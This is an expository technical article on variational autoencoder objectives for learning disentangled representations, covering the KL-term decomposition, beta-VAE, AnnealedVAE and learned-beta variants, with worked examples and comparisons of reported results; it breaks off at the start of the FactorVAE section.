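# Regularised VAE objectives for disentanglement and their controlled comparison

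## Factors of variation, variational autoencoders and the parts of the KL term

A disentangled representation describes data using separate numbers for separate underlying properties. For a picture of a chair, one number might represent the direction the chair faces and another its size, so turning the chair would change only the first. People can read such a description, and it may help a program that later has to learn a new task from few examples. Labelling the properties takes human labour, so researchers often try to find them from unlabelled images.

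Most of that research builds on the variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of neural networks that learn to compress data into a short vector and rebuild the data from it. Between 2017 and 2018, several groups changed the VAE's training loss, hoping to make each coordinate of the vector represent one property. Six of their objectives became the standard set: beta-VAE, AnnealedVAE, FactorVAE, beta-TCVAE, DIP-VAE-I and DIP-VAE-II. In *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations and their Evaluation*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) trained more than 14,000 models to compare all six on eight data sets. They found that random seeds and hyperparameters seemed to matter more than the choice of objective. Each of the six objectives reweights, constrains or adds to one term of the ordinary VAE loss, the KL term.

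### Factors of variation and the dSprites images

Researchers call the underlying properties factors of variation. In the usual model, as Locatello and colleagues describe it, a value is drawn for every factor, and an observation is then generated from those values. Nobody can list every factor behind a set of photographs, but the programmer chooses the factors for synthetic images, so researchers can use these images to check what a model has learned.

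Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017) built dSprites, the best-known synthetic set, as what they called a "unit test" of disentanglement. Each 64 by 64 pixel image shows a white square, ellipse or heart on black, in one of 6 sizes, 40 orientations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions. Colour is nominally a sixth factor, but it never varies. The set contains every combination exactly once, which gives 3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 = 737,280 images. The factors are therefore statistically independent across the set, so knowing that a shape is a heart doesn't help predict its position.

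Suppose a network turns each image into a vector of ten numbers, $z_1$ to $z_{10}$. This vector is the code, and each of its coordinates is a latent dimension. In a disentangled code for dSprites, one dimension would rise steadily as the shape moved right, but would not change when the shape moved down, grew, turned or was replaced by another shape. Four more dimensions would each follow one of the remaining factors, and the other five would be unused. In an entangled code, $z_1$ might instead hold the sum of the horizontal and vertical positions, and $z_2$ their difference. Simple arithmetic would still recover both positions, but moving the shape right would change two dimensions at once.

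Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, use roughly this definition, in which a change in one dimension corresponds to a change in one factor and the dimension is relatively insensitive to the others. They concede that it is simplistic because it does not allow for correlated or hierarchical factors. The field has no agreed formal definition, so researchers score codes in competing ways. Even dSprites fits the ideal imperfectly. Shape takes three unordered values while a VAE's dimensions are continuous, and Kim and Mnih's models captured position and size but did poorly on orientation and shape.

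### Building the variational autoencoder

Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced the VAE, and Rezende, Mohamed and Wierstra (2014), in *Stochastic Backpropagation and Approximate Inference in Deep Generative Models*, arrived at much the same method independently. The model starts from an assumption about how images arise. First comes a code $z$ from a fixed distribution, the prior. The standard choice is $p(z)=\mathcal N(0,I)$, which makes every dimension an independent bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A neural network, the decoder, then maps $z$ to a distribution over images, $p(x|z)$. For black-and-white images the decoder outputs a probability $y_i$ that pixel $i$ is white, and the log-probability of an actual image $x$ is

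$$\log p(x|z)=\sum_i \big[x_i\log y_i+(1-x_i)\log(1-y_i)\big].$$

Training ought to make the observed images probable, which means raising $\log p(x)$, where $p(x)=\int p(x|z)\,p(z)\,dz$. That integral runs over every possible code, and with a neural network inside it there is no practical way to compute it. The posterior $p(z|x)$, the distribution of codes that could have produced a given image, is out of reach for the same reason. The VAE therefore adds a second network, the encoder, to approximate the posterior. For each image the encoder outputs a mean $\mu_j(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j(x)$ for every latent dimension, and these define

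$$q(z|x)=\prod_j \mathcal N\big(z_j;\,\mu_j(x),\,\sigma_j^2(x)\big).$$

The product form makes the dimensions independent given the image. Kingma and Welling describe this as a simplifying choice that the method does not require.

The training objective follows from a short piece of algebra, given here as in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019). Since $\log p(x)$ does not involve $z$, averaging it over $q(z|x)$ leaves it unchanged. Replace $p(x)$ by $p(x,z)/p(z|x)$, then multiply and divide by $q(z|x)$:

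$$\log p(x)=\mathbb E_{q(z|x)}\!\left[\log\frac{p(x,z)}{q(z|x)}\right]+\mathbb E_{q(z|x)}\!\left[\log\frac{q(z|x)}{p(z|x)}\right].$$

The last expectation is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. In general $\mathrm{KL}(a\,\|\,b)=\mathbb E_a[\log(a/b)]$. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions coincide. The other expectation therefore cannot exceed $\log p(x)$, and for that reason it has the name evidence lower bound, or ELBO. The gap between the two is exactly the encoder's error in approximating the posterior. Writing $p(x,z)$ as $p(x|z)\,p(z)$ puts the bound in the form that every later objective modifies:

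$$\mathrm{ELBO}(x)=\mathbb E_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The expected log-likelihood on the left is the reconstruction term: it is high when codes drawn for an image lead the decoder back to that image. The divergence on the right, averaged over the data set, is the KL term. With a Gaussian encoder and a standard normal prior it has a closed form for each image,

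$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)=\tfrac12\sum_j\big(\mu_j^2+\sigma_j^2-1-\log\sigma_j^2\big).$$

A dimension adds nothing to the KL term when $\mu_j=0$ and $\sigma_j=1$, because its distribution for the image then matches the prior. A dimension that places the image at 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1 adds about 2.3 nats (a nat is the unit of information under natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits), mostly because the standard deviation is so small. Reconstruction improves as the encoder gives different images narrow, well-separated code distributions, but the KL term reaches its minimum of zero only when every image has the same code distribution, which makes the code useless.

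Training a VAE by gradient descent requires differentiating through the random draw of $z$. To make this possible, the VAE draws noise $\epsilon_j$ from a standard normal distribution and sets $z_j=\mu_j(x)+\sigma_j(x)\,\epsilon_j$, so the noise does not depend on the network's parameters. Kingma and Welling found that one draw per image was sufficient as long as each training batch was large enough, for instance 100 images.

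### Sampled codes and mean codes

Each image now has two vectors that could count as its code. The decoder trains on the sampled code, which is the random draw $z$. Most researchers use the mean code, the vector $\mu(x)$, as the representation after training.

The sampled code and the mean code can differ greatly in how strongly their dimensions correlate. The encoder's noise is independent across dimensions, so it adds nothing to the covariance between two of them, and $\mathrm{Cov}(z_i,z_j)=\mathrm{Cov}(\mu_i,\mu_j)$. It does add to each variance, since $\mathrm{Var}(z_j)=\mathrm{Var}(\mu_j)+\mathbb E[\sigma_j^2]$. Suppose the means of two dimensions both follow the same weak signal, with variance 0.01, while the noise in each dimension has variance 0.99. The sampled codes then have a correlation of 0.01, and anyone testing them would probably call them independent, but the mean codes have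 a correlation of 1. A penalty on the sampled code can therefore remove nearly all dependence there and still leave it in the mean code, which is the vector people go on to use.

### The aggregate posterior and total correlation

Claims about independence between latent dimensions concern the codes of the data set as a whole. The relevant distribution is the aggregate posterior,

$$q(z)=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N q(z|x_n),$$

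the average of the encoder's distributions over all $N$ images. Drawing from it is easy: pick an image at random, then draw a code for it. Computing its density at a point is costly, because for dSprites the sum has 737,280 terms.

The dimensions are independent within each component of this mixture, but usually not in the mixture as a whole. For example, suppose a data set has two images, with mean codes (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and very little noise. The two dimensions vary independently for each image, but across both images the sign of one dimension determines the sign of the other.

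Total correlation (TC) measures this dependence. It is the divergence between the joint distribution and the product of its marginals, and equally the amount by which the entropies of the single dimensions add up to more than the entropy of the whole:

$$\mathrm{TC}(z)=\mathrm{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big)=\sum_j H(z_j)-H(z).$$

Total correlation (TC) is zero if and only if the dimensions are independent (Gao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2018, *Auto-Encoding Total Correlation Explanation*). With two dimensions, it equals the mutual information between them. The name is slightly misleading because TC measures every kind of dependence, including kinds for which the ordinary correlation coefficient is zero.

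Kim and Mnih regard low TC as necessary but not sufficient for disentangling independent factors. In one of their examples, the encoder gives every image the prior as its code distribution, so TC is zero and the code carries no information. In a subtler one, all dimensions but one collapse to the prior, and TC is again zero, however many factors the remaining dimension mixes.

### Splitting the KL term

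Hoffman and Johnson (2016), in *ELBO surgery*, showed that the aggregate posterior is already present inside the ordinary VAE loss. Start from the average divergence and insert $q(z)$ above and below the line:

$$\mathbb E_{p(x)}\big[\mathrm{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z))\big]=\mathbb E\!\left[\log\frac{q(z|x)}{q(z)}\right]+\mathbb E\!\left[\log\frac{q(z)}{p(z)}\right]=I(x;z)+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

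Here $p(x)$ is the uniform distribution over the data set. The mutual information $I(x;z)$ is how much a sampled code reduces uncertainty about which image it came from. The remaining divergence measures how far the distribution of codes across the whole data set is from the prior.

The mutual information is at most $\log N$, the information needed to identify one image among $N$. For dSprites this maximum is 13.5 nats. Because the factors are independent, it is the sum of their separate contributions: about 3.5 nats for each position coordinate, 3.7 for orientation, 1.8 for size and 1.1 for shape. Hoffman and Johnson measured the two parts of the KL term on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits for which $\log N$ is 11.0. With two latent dimensions, the KL term was 7.41 nats, of which 7.20 was mutual information and 0.21 was mismatch with the prior. With ten dimensions it was 19.17,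 of which 10.82 was mutual information and 8.35 was mismatch. The ten-dimensional encoder had therefore given almost every image its own region of the latent space, and a large share of the KL term came from the difference between the overall distribution of codes and a standard normal. Hoffman and Johnson were not studying disentanglement, and they concluded that VAEs might do better with more flexible priors.

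The split matters for disentanglement because the prior has independent dimensions. Kim and Mnih argue that pushing $q(z)$ towards this prior encourages independence, whereas reducing $I(x;z)$ removes information that the decoder needs. But a mismatch of 8.35 nats between $q(z)$ and the prior could come from dependence between dimensions or from single dimensions with the wrong shape or scale, and the two-way split cannot distinguish these causes.

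Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, took it one step further. Inserting the product of marginals $\prod_j q(z_j)$ into the mismatch, and using the fact that $p(z)=\prod_j p(z_j)$, they obtained

$$\mathbb E_{p(x)}\big[\mathrm{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z))\big]=I(x;z)+\mathrm{TC}(z)+\sum_j \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_j)\,\|\,p(z_j)\big).$$

The final sum, the dimension-wise KL, grows when the overall distribution of any single dimension moves away from a standard normal, regardless of the other dimensions. Beta-VAE multiplies the whole KL term by a constant, and Chen and colleagues attribute its success to one part of that term, the total correlation. FactorVAE and beta-TCVAE put extra weight on that part alone, while the DIP-VAE objectives add a penalty on the mismatch between $q(z)$ and the prior.

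### Why the KL term alone does not favour independence

Read quickly, the three-way split suggests that an ordinary VAE already penalises dependence, since total correlation is one of the parts and has a plus sign. The closed form of the KL term shows otherwise. Averaged over the data set, it is

$$\tfrac12\sum_j\big(\mathbb E[\mu_j^2]+\mathbb E[\sigma_j^2]-1-\mathbb E[\log\sigma_j^2]\big),$$

and every quantity in it belongs to one dimension. Take a trained encoder, collect the values of $\mu_2$ and $\sigma_2$ it gives to all the images, and deal them out again to the images at random. Any dependence between the second dimension and the others disappears, apart from chance. The KL term does not change at all.

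Something else in the split must therefore rise when total correlation falls, and the entropies show what it is. The mutual information between image and code is $H(z)-H(z|x)$. With a factorised encoder, $H(z|x)$ is just the sum of the single-dimension entropies $H(z_j|x)$. Subtracting $I(x;z)$ from the sum of the single-dimension informations $I(x;z_j)$ then leaves $\sum_j H(z_j)-H(z)$, which is the total correlation:

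$$I(x;z)+\mathrm{TC}(z)=\sum_j I(x;z_j).$$

Yang, Bi and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Better Understanding of Disentangled Representations via Mutual Information*, prove a more general version, with an extra term for encoders whose dimensions are dependent even for a fixed image. Gao and colleagues found the same cancellation starting from a different goal, which was to learn codes that explain the dependence among pixels but have little total correlation themselves. When they assumed a factorised encoder, the two total-correlation terms in their objective became sums of mutual informations, and the bound they derived had the same form as the ELBO.

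So if the statistics of each dimension stay fixed, any increase in total correlation reduces mutual information by the same amount, and vice versa. Total correlation here is redundancy, meaning information about the image that the code holds more than once and that the KL term penalises each time.

A toy case makes the trade visible. Take four equally common images, each showing a white square in one corner, so that the only factors are left or right and top or bottom. Two latent dimensions encode them, both with $\sigma=0.1$. In a separated code, $z_1$ has mean $+0.995$ or $-0.995$ according to horizontal position and $z_2$ does the same for vertical position. In a redundant code both dimensions follow horizontal position. A rotated code turns the separated one by 45 degrees, so that each dimension mixes the two factors. The closed form and the identities above give these values, in nats:

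| Code | KL term | Mutual information | Total correlation | Dimension-wise KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separated | 4.605 | 1.386 | 0 | 3.219 |
| Redundant | 4.605 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 3.219 |
| Rotated | 4.605 | 1.386 | 0.693 | 2.526 |

The KL term is the same for all three codes, so only the reconstruction term distinguishes the separated code from the redundant one. The decoder cannot tell from the redundant code whether the square is at the top or the bottom, so its best output for every pixel in the two candidate corners is a probability of one half. If the square covers 100 pixels, this adds 200 × 0.693, or about 139 nats, to the reconstruction loss for each image. An ordinary VAE will avoid this code because an independent code carries more information for the same KL term. Without the reconstruction term, the objective would not favour either code.

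The rotated code has as much total correlation as the redundant code, but it distinguishes all four images, and a decoder that first undoes the rotation reconstructs them exactly as well as the separated code's decoder does. Compared with the separated code, its total correlation is 0.693 nats higher and its dimension-wise KL is 0.693 nats lower, so the two codes have the same ELBO. A loss with extra weight on total correlation would rank the separated code higher. The ELBOs are exactly equal because both dimensions have the same amount of noise, which the rotation leaves unchanged.

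The cancellation also depends on the encoder's product form, which Kingma and Welling chose for simplicity. Yang and colleagues consider this form an overlooked inductive bias, and tested the idea by giving the encoder correlated noise instead. On dSprites and two sets of object images, SmallNORB and Cars3D, the codes became highly entangled, as measured by a standard disentanglement score. This happened with the plain VAE and also with FactorVAE and beta-TCVAE, whose losses penalise total correlation directly.

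## Limiting capacity: beta-VAE and AnnealedVAE

Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, changed the ordinary VAE loss by a single number. They multiplied the KL term by a constant, beta:

$$\mathcal L_\beta(x)=\mathbb E_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

Setting $\beta=1$ gives the ELBO, and *beta-VAE* proposed values above 1 for disentanglement. Its precursor, *Early Visual Concept Learning* (2016), took its motivation from neuroscience and listed continuous data, reduced redundancy and statistical independence as constraints that help a network find visual factors.

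### Beta as a price on information

Higgins and colleagues derived the objective from a constrained problem, which is to reconstruct the data as well as possible while keeping the KL term below a limit $\varepsilon$:

$$\max\ \mathbb E_{p(x)}\,\mathbb E_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)<\varepsilon.$$

The usual method for such problems moves the constraint into the objective with a multiplier, here called beta:

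$$\mathbb E_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)]-\beta\big(\mathrm{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z))-\varepsilon\big).$$

For a fixed beta, the product $\beta\varepsilon$ does not depend on the networks, and dropping it leaves the beta-VAE objective. If $G(\varepsilon)$ is the best reconstruction term achievable under the limit $\varepsilon$, then beta equals the slope $dG/d\varepsilon$, the number of nats of log-likelihood gained for each extra nat of KL allowed. With $\beta=4$, extra information in the code raises the objective only if it improves the reconstruction term by more than 4 nats for each nat of KL. The limit that corresponds to a given beta depends on the data and the networks, so no formula gives the best beta in advance. Higgins and colleagues chose it with a labelled score or by looking at decoded images.

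The KL term is the sum of the mutual information, the total correlation and the dimension-wise KL, and beta multiplies all three equally. Higgins and colleagues expected the factorised prior to push the code's dimensions towards independence. A larger beta penalises redundancy more, but it does not change the ranking of codes with equal KL terms. In the four-image example above, raising beta from 1 to 4 adds the same 13.8 nats to the loss of every code, so the separated and rotated codes stay tied. If beta-VAE tends to find the separated code, the cause must be something other than the size of the penalty.

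### The 2017 experiments

Higgins and colleagues first compared models by eye, using latent traversals. They took an image's code, varied one dimension from −3 to 3, and decoded the results. They used photographs of celebrities (CelebA, with beta = 250), rendered chairs (beta = 5) and rendered faces (beta = 20). The baselines were the ordinary VAE, an adversarially trained generator called InfoGAN, and DC-IGN, which learns with partial labels. On the chairs, beta-VAE had separate dimensions for viewing angle, width and leg style, while the ordinary VAE mixed width with leg style. On CelebA, the ordinary VAE mixed head angle with emotion and gender. InfoGAN sometimes found a factor that beta-VAE did not cleanly separate, such as the presence of sunglasses.

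For a numerical comparison, Higgins et al. used the dSprites images, ten latent dimensions and $\beta=4$. Their score, now known as the BetaVAE score, is the accuracy of a linear classifier that uses the differences between the codes of paired images to identify which factor the paired images share.

| Representation | Score |
|---|---|
| True factor values | 100% |
| DC-IGN | 99.3% |
| Beta-VAE | 99.23% |
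| Principal component analysis (PCA), ten components | 84.9% |
| InfoGAN | 73.5% |
| Ordinary VAE | 61.58% |
| Raw pixels | 45.75% |
| Untrained VAE | 44.14% |
| Independent component analysis (ICA) | 42.03% |

Higgins and colleagues claimed in 2017 that beta-VAE significantly outperformed the unsupervised baselines, matched a method that used labels, and was stable to train. The 38-point gap over the ordinary VAE is large, but the published figures exclude the worst results. They trained ten models per setting with different random seeds, scored each one three times, and discarded the lower half of the thirty scores to remove runs that had diverged, so the reported margin of ±0.1 points leaves out most of the variation between seeds. Jeong and Song (2019), in *Learning Discrete and Continuous Factors of Data via Alternating Disentanglement*, later ran the same setting, ten dimensions and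 $\beta=4$, with ten seeds and kept every run. On a stricter score, the mean was 74.4, the standard deviation 7.7 and the best run 88.4. The means cannot be compared because the scores differ, but a spread that large is hard to reconcile with a margin of 0.1.

A high BetaVAE score also does not guarantee that the code represents every factor. The 2017 test covered only the four factors other than shape. Kim and Mnih trained a beta-VAE that used only three dimensions, for the two positions and size, and ignored orientation. It still scored 100%, because the classifier could identify orientation as the one case in which none of the three dimensions stayed constant. In a second test, Higgins and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict the value of each of the five factors. Beta-VAE averaged 43.0% and the ordinary VAE 21.8%, but PCA, a linear method, reached 41.3%, so it already provided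 much of the information that beta-VAE made available to a linear classifier.

### Why reconstruction gets worse

A small model shows what a larger beta does to a code that is already disentangled. Suppose a factor $s$ has a standard normal distribution and one latent dimension to itself. The encoder gives that dimension the mean $\sqrt{1-\sigma^2}\,s$ and the variance $\sigma^2$, which makes its overall distribution match the prior exactly. The KL term for the dimension is then $-\tfrac12\log\sigma^2$, and the decoder's best estimate of $s$ has a mean squared error of $\sigma^2$. If complete ignorance of the factor would add $w$ nats to the reconstruction loss, and the loss grows in proportion to squared error, the factor contributes

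$$w\,\sigma^2-\frac{\beta}{2}\log\sigma^2$$

to the total loss. The minimum is at $\sigma^2=\beta/(2w)$, as long as that is below 1. When $\beta\ge 2w$ the best choice is $\sigma^2=1$: the dimension collapses to the prior and the code drops the factor.

Take three factors with invented weights of 100, 10 and 2 nats, standing for position, size and orientation:

| Factor | $w$ | KL at $\beta=1$ | Reconstruction loss | KL at $\beta=4$ | Reconstruction loss |
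|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 100 | 2.65 | 0.5 | 1.96 | 2 |
| Size | 10 | 1.50 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 2 |
| Orientation | 2 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | | 4.84 | 1.5 | 2.76 | 6 |

Total correlation was zero at both settings, so the larger beta had no dependence between latents to remove. Raising beta reduced the mutual information from 4.84 to 2.76 nats and quadrupled the reconstruction loss, and the latents no longer encoded orientation.

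Higgins and colleagues saw the same pattern in trained networks. Larger values of beta often improved disentanglement, but they blurred the reconstructions and lost factors that change only a few pixels. As beta increased, their disentanglement score rose and then fell. They attributed the fall to a code with too little capacity for all the factors, which then has to compress several of them together. They therefore advised against choosing a model by its reconstruction quality.

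The position of the peak depends on the set-up, so a beta that works on one data set is a poor guide to the right value for another. Higgins and colleagues compared settings using the normalised value $\beta M/N$, where $M$ is the number of latent dimensions and $N$ the number of pixel values, and found that codes with more dimensions needed stronger pressure. The normalised value is about 0.01 for $\beta=4$ on dSprites, and about 0.65 for $\beta=250$ on CelebA with 32 dimensions and 12,288 pixel values.

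### The bottleneck argument

In *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018) tried to explain why training favours separated codes over rotated codes that score equally well. They treated each latent dimension as a noisy channel. The KL term is an upper limit on the information that the channels carry, and it can grow only if the encoder spreads the means of different images apart or narrows the noise around them. Under a strong penalty, the code distributions of different images must overlap, so the decoder will sometimes receive a code that fits another image better. This adds least to the reconstruction error when the two images look alike, so training places similar images close together in the code.

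They illustrated this with images of a blurred dot that varied only in its horizontal and vertical position. An ordinary VAE spread these two factors over four latent dimensions, and in places a small step in the code made the dot jump. With $\beta=150$, the model used two dimensions, and small steps always moved the dot slightly.

Placing similar images together does not fix the direction of the axes, as Burgess and colleagues acknowledge, because rotating the code preserves distances. The second step of their argument is that the factors affect reconstruction differently. An error of a few pixels in position greatly lowers the likelihood of a dSprites image, whereas an error in orientation lowers it much less. The best code therefore gives position less noise than orientation, as in the table above. But the encoder's noise is independent across dimensions, so it can assign different amounts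 of noise only along the axes. A code that mixed position and orientation in both dimensions could not encode one more precisely than the other, which favours using one dimension per factor.

### AnnealedVAE: raising the capacity during training

If factors differ in how much they help reconstruction, a code with very little capacity should hold only the most useful one, and the others should enter as capacity grows. Burgess and colleagues built this into the training with the objective

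$$\mathbb E_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)]-\gamma\,\big|\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)-C\big|,$$

where $C$ is a target for the KL term that rises during training. Locatello and colleagues later named the method AnnealedVAE. With $\gamma=1000$, every nat above the target costs 1,000 nats of loss, and so does every nat below it, so the KL term stays close to $C$. At $C=0$ the objective is a beta-VAE with $\beta=\gamma$, as *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) notes. Beta-VAE fixes the price of information and lets the amount adjust, while AnnealedVAE fixes the amount.

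As $C$ rises from zero in the example with three invented factors, every nat first goes to position, where it reduces the loss fastest. At 1.15 nats, the loss from position has fallen from 100 to 10, which equals the loss from knowing nothing about size. A little more capacity would now reduce the loss equally in either dimension, so the size dimension departs from the prior and the two share the added capacity. Orientation starts to receive capacity at 2.76 nats, when the losses from position and size have each fallen to 2, equal to the loss from orientation. The marginal value of a nat, which is the beta that would produce the same code, drops from 200 at the start to 20 when size enters and 4 when orientation does.

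Burgess and colleagues tested the predicted order on dSprites with a simplified model. It received the true factors as input and learned only how much noise to add to each before decoding, while $C$ rose from 0.5 to 25 nats. Below 5 nats, only the two position coordinates had a KL above zero, and they shared the capacity equally. The model began to encode size at about 6 nats, and size was visible in the reconstructions at 7.3. Shape was visible at 15.4 nats and orientation at 23.8.

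Burgess and colleagues then trained the full AnnealedVAE on coloured dSprites and the chairs. On coloured dSprites, $C$ rose linearly from 0 to 25 nats over 100,000 steps. For CelebA, the final value of $C$ was 50 nats. Traversals of the coloured shapes showed separate dimensions for position, size, shape, rotation and colour, and the reconstructions were hard to tell from the originals by eye. They concluded that the schedule gave robust disentanglement without the earlier loss of reconstruction quality. They supported this with pictures and reported no disentanglement score.

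### How much capacity dSprites needs

Identifying one dSprites image takes about 13.5 nats, as calculated above. The mutual information between image and code cannot exceed the KL term, so the final value of $C$ limits how much information about the image the code can hold.

At 5 nats, the code can at best sort the images into about $e^5\approx148$ equally common groups of some 5,000 images each. This is too few to encode both position coordinates, which need 6.9 nats. A limit of 10 nats allows about 22,000 groups. In principle that is just enough for position, size and shape, which together need 9.8 nats, but it leaves almost nothing for orientation, which needs 3.7. Gaussian channels are less efficient than this ideal. In the simplified model, shape became visible only at 15.4 nats. A final capacity of 25 nats is enough for all the factors, both in the ideal case and in the simplified model.

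The later comparison by Locatello and colleagues includes all three values, with final capacities ranging from 5 to 100 nats. AnnealedVAE models trained on dSprites with a limit of 5 or 10 nats therefore cannot encode all five factors, whatever the random seed.

High limits create a different problem, because the loss still forces the KL term up to its target $C$ after the mutual information stops at 13.5 nats. Total correlation and mismatch between single dimensions and the prior must together supply at least 11.5 nats at $C=25$ and at least 86.5 nats at $C=100$. The objective does not specify which of the two will grow. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *DEFT*, measured a widening gap between $C$ and the mutual information as they trained AnnealedVAE on dSprites.

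### Where the argument may fail

An encoder can compress images efficiently without separating their factors of variation, since it could number the images in any order and use just as few nats. The argument that limiting capacity leads to disentanglement therefore needs several further assumptions, each of which can be checked.

Beta-VAE needs images with similar factor values to have similar pixels. Higgins and colleagues had already found signs of this dependence when disentanglement scores fell after they thinned out the factor values in dSprites, which made neighbouring images differ more. The smaller data set was not the whole cause, because a subset with about 55% of the images that kept neighbouring values close still gave disentangled codes. *Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement* (Michlo, Klein and James, 2022) tested the assumption more directly.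 Michlo and colleagues measured the reconstruction loss between pairs of images and found that in standard benchmarks it tends to grow with the distance between factor values. They then constructed data without this property. For example, if a chess piece can stand only in the middle of a square, two pictures differ by the same number of pixels whether the piece has moved one square or seven. A person would identify the factors in such data immediately, but VAE-based methods failed to disentangle them until Michlo and colleagues changed the reconstruction loss. They conclude that beta-VAE disentangles the benchmarks by accident. The experiment shows at least that the penalty is insufficient without suitable data and a suitable reconstruction loss.

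The factors must also differ in their effect on reconstruction, but horizontal and vertical position in dSprites do not. They received equal capacity in the simplified model, so unequal noise gives no reason to keep them on separate axes. Higgins and colleagues nevertheless found that position dimensions usually lined up with the horizontal and vertical directions, though they noted that nothing guaranteed this. The simplified model took the separate factors as inputs and could not mix them, so it tested the order in which factors enter a code but not whether an encoder trained on pixels would separate them. Later work that likens beta-VAE to PCA explains the axes more precisely.

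Even when factors differ in their effect on the reconstruction loss, the difference reflects how much each one changes the pixels, not how important it is. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* describes two colour factors with the same number of values, one for the whole background and one for a small cube. They carry equal information, but the background colour affects the reconstruction loss far more, so a tight bottleneck would favour it even if the cube's colour mattered more to the user.

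The argument also depends on the encoder's noise being independent across latent dimensions. With correlated noise, the encoder could give two factors different precision even if they were encoded along rotated axes, so the factors' unequal effects on reconstruction would no longer favour one factor per dimension.

Finally, the schedule works only if each factor stays in its dimension once learned. Wu and colleagues tracked the information about each factor as $C$ rose. The dimension most informative about size lost information about it after 50,000 steps, which they describe as diffusing into other dimensions. AnnealedVAE's disentanglement scores rose early, then declined gradually after about 10,000 steps. These results count against the expectation that new capacity leaves earlier factors undisturbed. Nothing in the objective keeps them undisturbed, since $C$ limits the sum over all dimensions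 and any of them can absorb the increase.

### Scheduling beta, or learning it

Jeong and Song addressed that weakness by relaxing the penalty on one dimension at a time. Every dimension starts with a beta of 10, and at fixed intervals the beta of one more dimension drops to a low value. On dSprites, their method averaged 81.7 over ten seeds with a standard deviation of 3.0, while beta-VAE averaged 74.4 with a standard deviation of 7.7. Wu and colleagues found that this method also lost information from the best dimensions during training. They instead train groups of dimensions in stages and slow the learning of the earlier groups. *β-Annealed Variational Autoencoder for glitches* (2021) uses a simpler schedule that lowers beta linearly from a high value to 1. This schedule needs no target $C$, and training ends with the ordinary VAE loss, which helps reconstruction.

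Mogultay Ozcan, Kalkan and Yarman-Vural (2025), in *L-VAE*, let gradient descent set the balance. They minimise

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_0^2}L_R+\frac{1}{\sigma_1^2}L_{KL}+\sigma_0^2+\sigma_1^2,$$

where $L_R$ is the reconstruction loss, $L_{KL}$ is the KL term, and $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_1$ are trainable numbers unrelated to the encoder's noise. The last two terms stop the weights from shrinking to zero. The ratio $\sigma_0^2/\sigma_1^2$ plays the part of beta. For given losses, the minimum lies at $\sigma_0^2=\sqrt{L_R}$ and $\sigma_1^2=\sqrt{L_{KL}}$, so the learned beta moves towards $\sqrt{L_R/L_{KL}}$. It balances the sizes of the two losses, and nothing in the formula refers to factors.

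They tested L-VAE on dSprites and on three more realistic datasets, MPI3D, Falcor3D and Isaac3D. The table compares it with two beta-VAEs, one with beta chosen from 2 and 4, and one with beta fixed from the start at the value L-VAE had learned. MIG is a disentanglement score that rises when one dimension holds much more information about a factor than any other dimension does.

| Data set | Learned beta | Reconstruction loss: chosen beta / L-VAE / fixed at learned beta | MIG: chosen beta / L-VAE / fixed at learned beta |
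|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 1.39 | 25.04 / 21.14 / 18.13 | 0.30 / 0.30 / 0.16 |
| MPI3D | 1.05 | 15.31 / 10.79 / 10.63 | 0.16 / 0.16 / 0.17 |
| Falcor3D | 2.34 | 105.17 / 97.97 / 98.36 | 0.07 / 0.05 / 0.12 |
| Isaac3D | 0.95 | 17.08 / 12.97 / 12.35 | 0.22 / 0.17 / 0.07 |

L-VAE reconstructed better than the chosen beta-VAE on all four datasets, but its MIG was no higher on any of them. On Kim and Mnih's score, L-VAE did better on three datasets but much worse on Falcor3D (0.47 against 0.61). Learning the weight during training improved MIG on dSprites and Isaac3D, but the fixed value did better on Falcor3D. Mogultay Ozcan and colleagues report one figure per model and score, with no spread over seeds, so small differences in the table mean little.

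They also stress that values of beta below 1 can improve disentanglement, contrary to the 2017 advice. Part of the disagreement may come from how beta is scaled. They used squared error as the reconstruction loss, which amounts to a Gaussian decoder with a fixed variance, and assuming a different variance would rescale beta.

L-VAE removes the search over beta, but other settings still depend on labels. Mogultay Ozcan and colleagues set the number of latent dimensions to the number of labelled factors, and chose the batch size, learning rate and stopping point using the BetaVAE score on labelled validation images.

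## Penalising total correlation: FactorVAE and beta-TCVAE

Raising beta in beta-VAE increases the penalty on all three parts of the KL term, so it reduces the information in the code as well as the dependence between its dimensions. In 2018, Kim and Mnih (FactorVAE) and Chen and colleagues (beta-TCVAE) proposed putting the extra weight on total correlation alone.

### Two forms of one objective

FactorVAE subtracts a multiple of the total correlation from the ELBO:

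$$\mathcal L_{\text{Factor}}=\mathrm{ELBO}-\gamma\,\mathrm{TC}(z).$$

Beta-TCVAE starts from the three-way split of the KL term and gives each part its own weight:

$$\mathbb E[\log p(x|z)]-\alpha\,I(x;z)-\beta\,\mathrm{TC}(z)-\delta\sum_j\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_j)\,\|\,p(z_j)\big).$$

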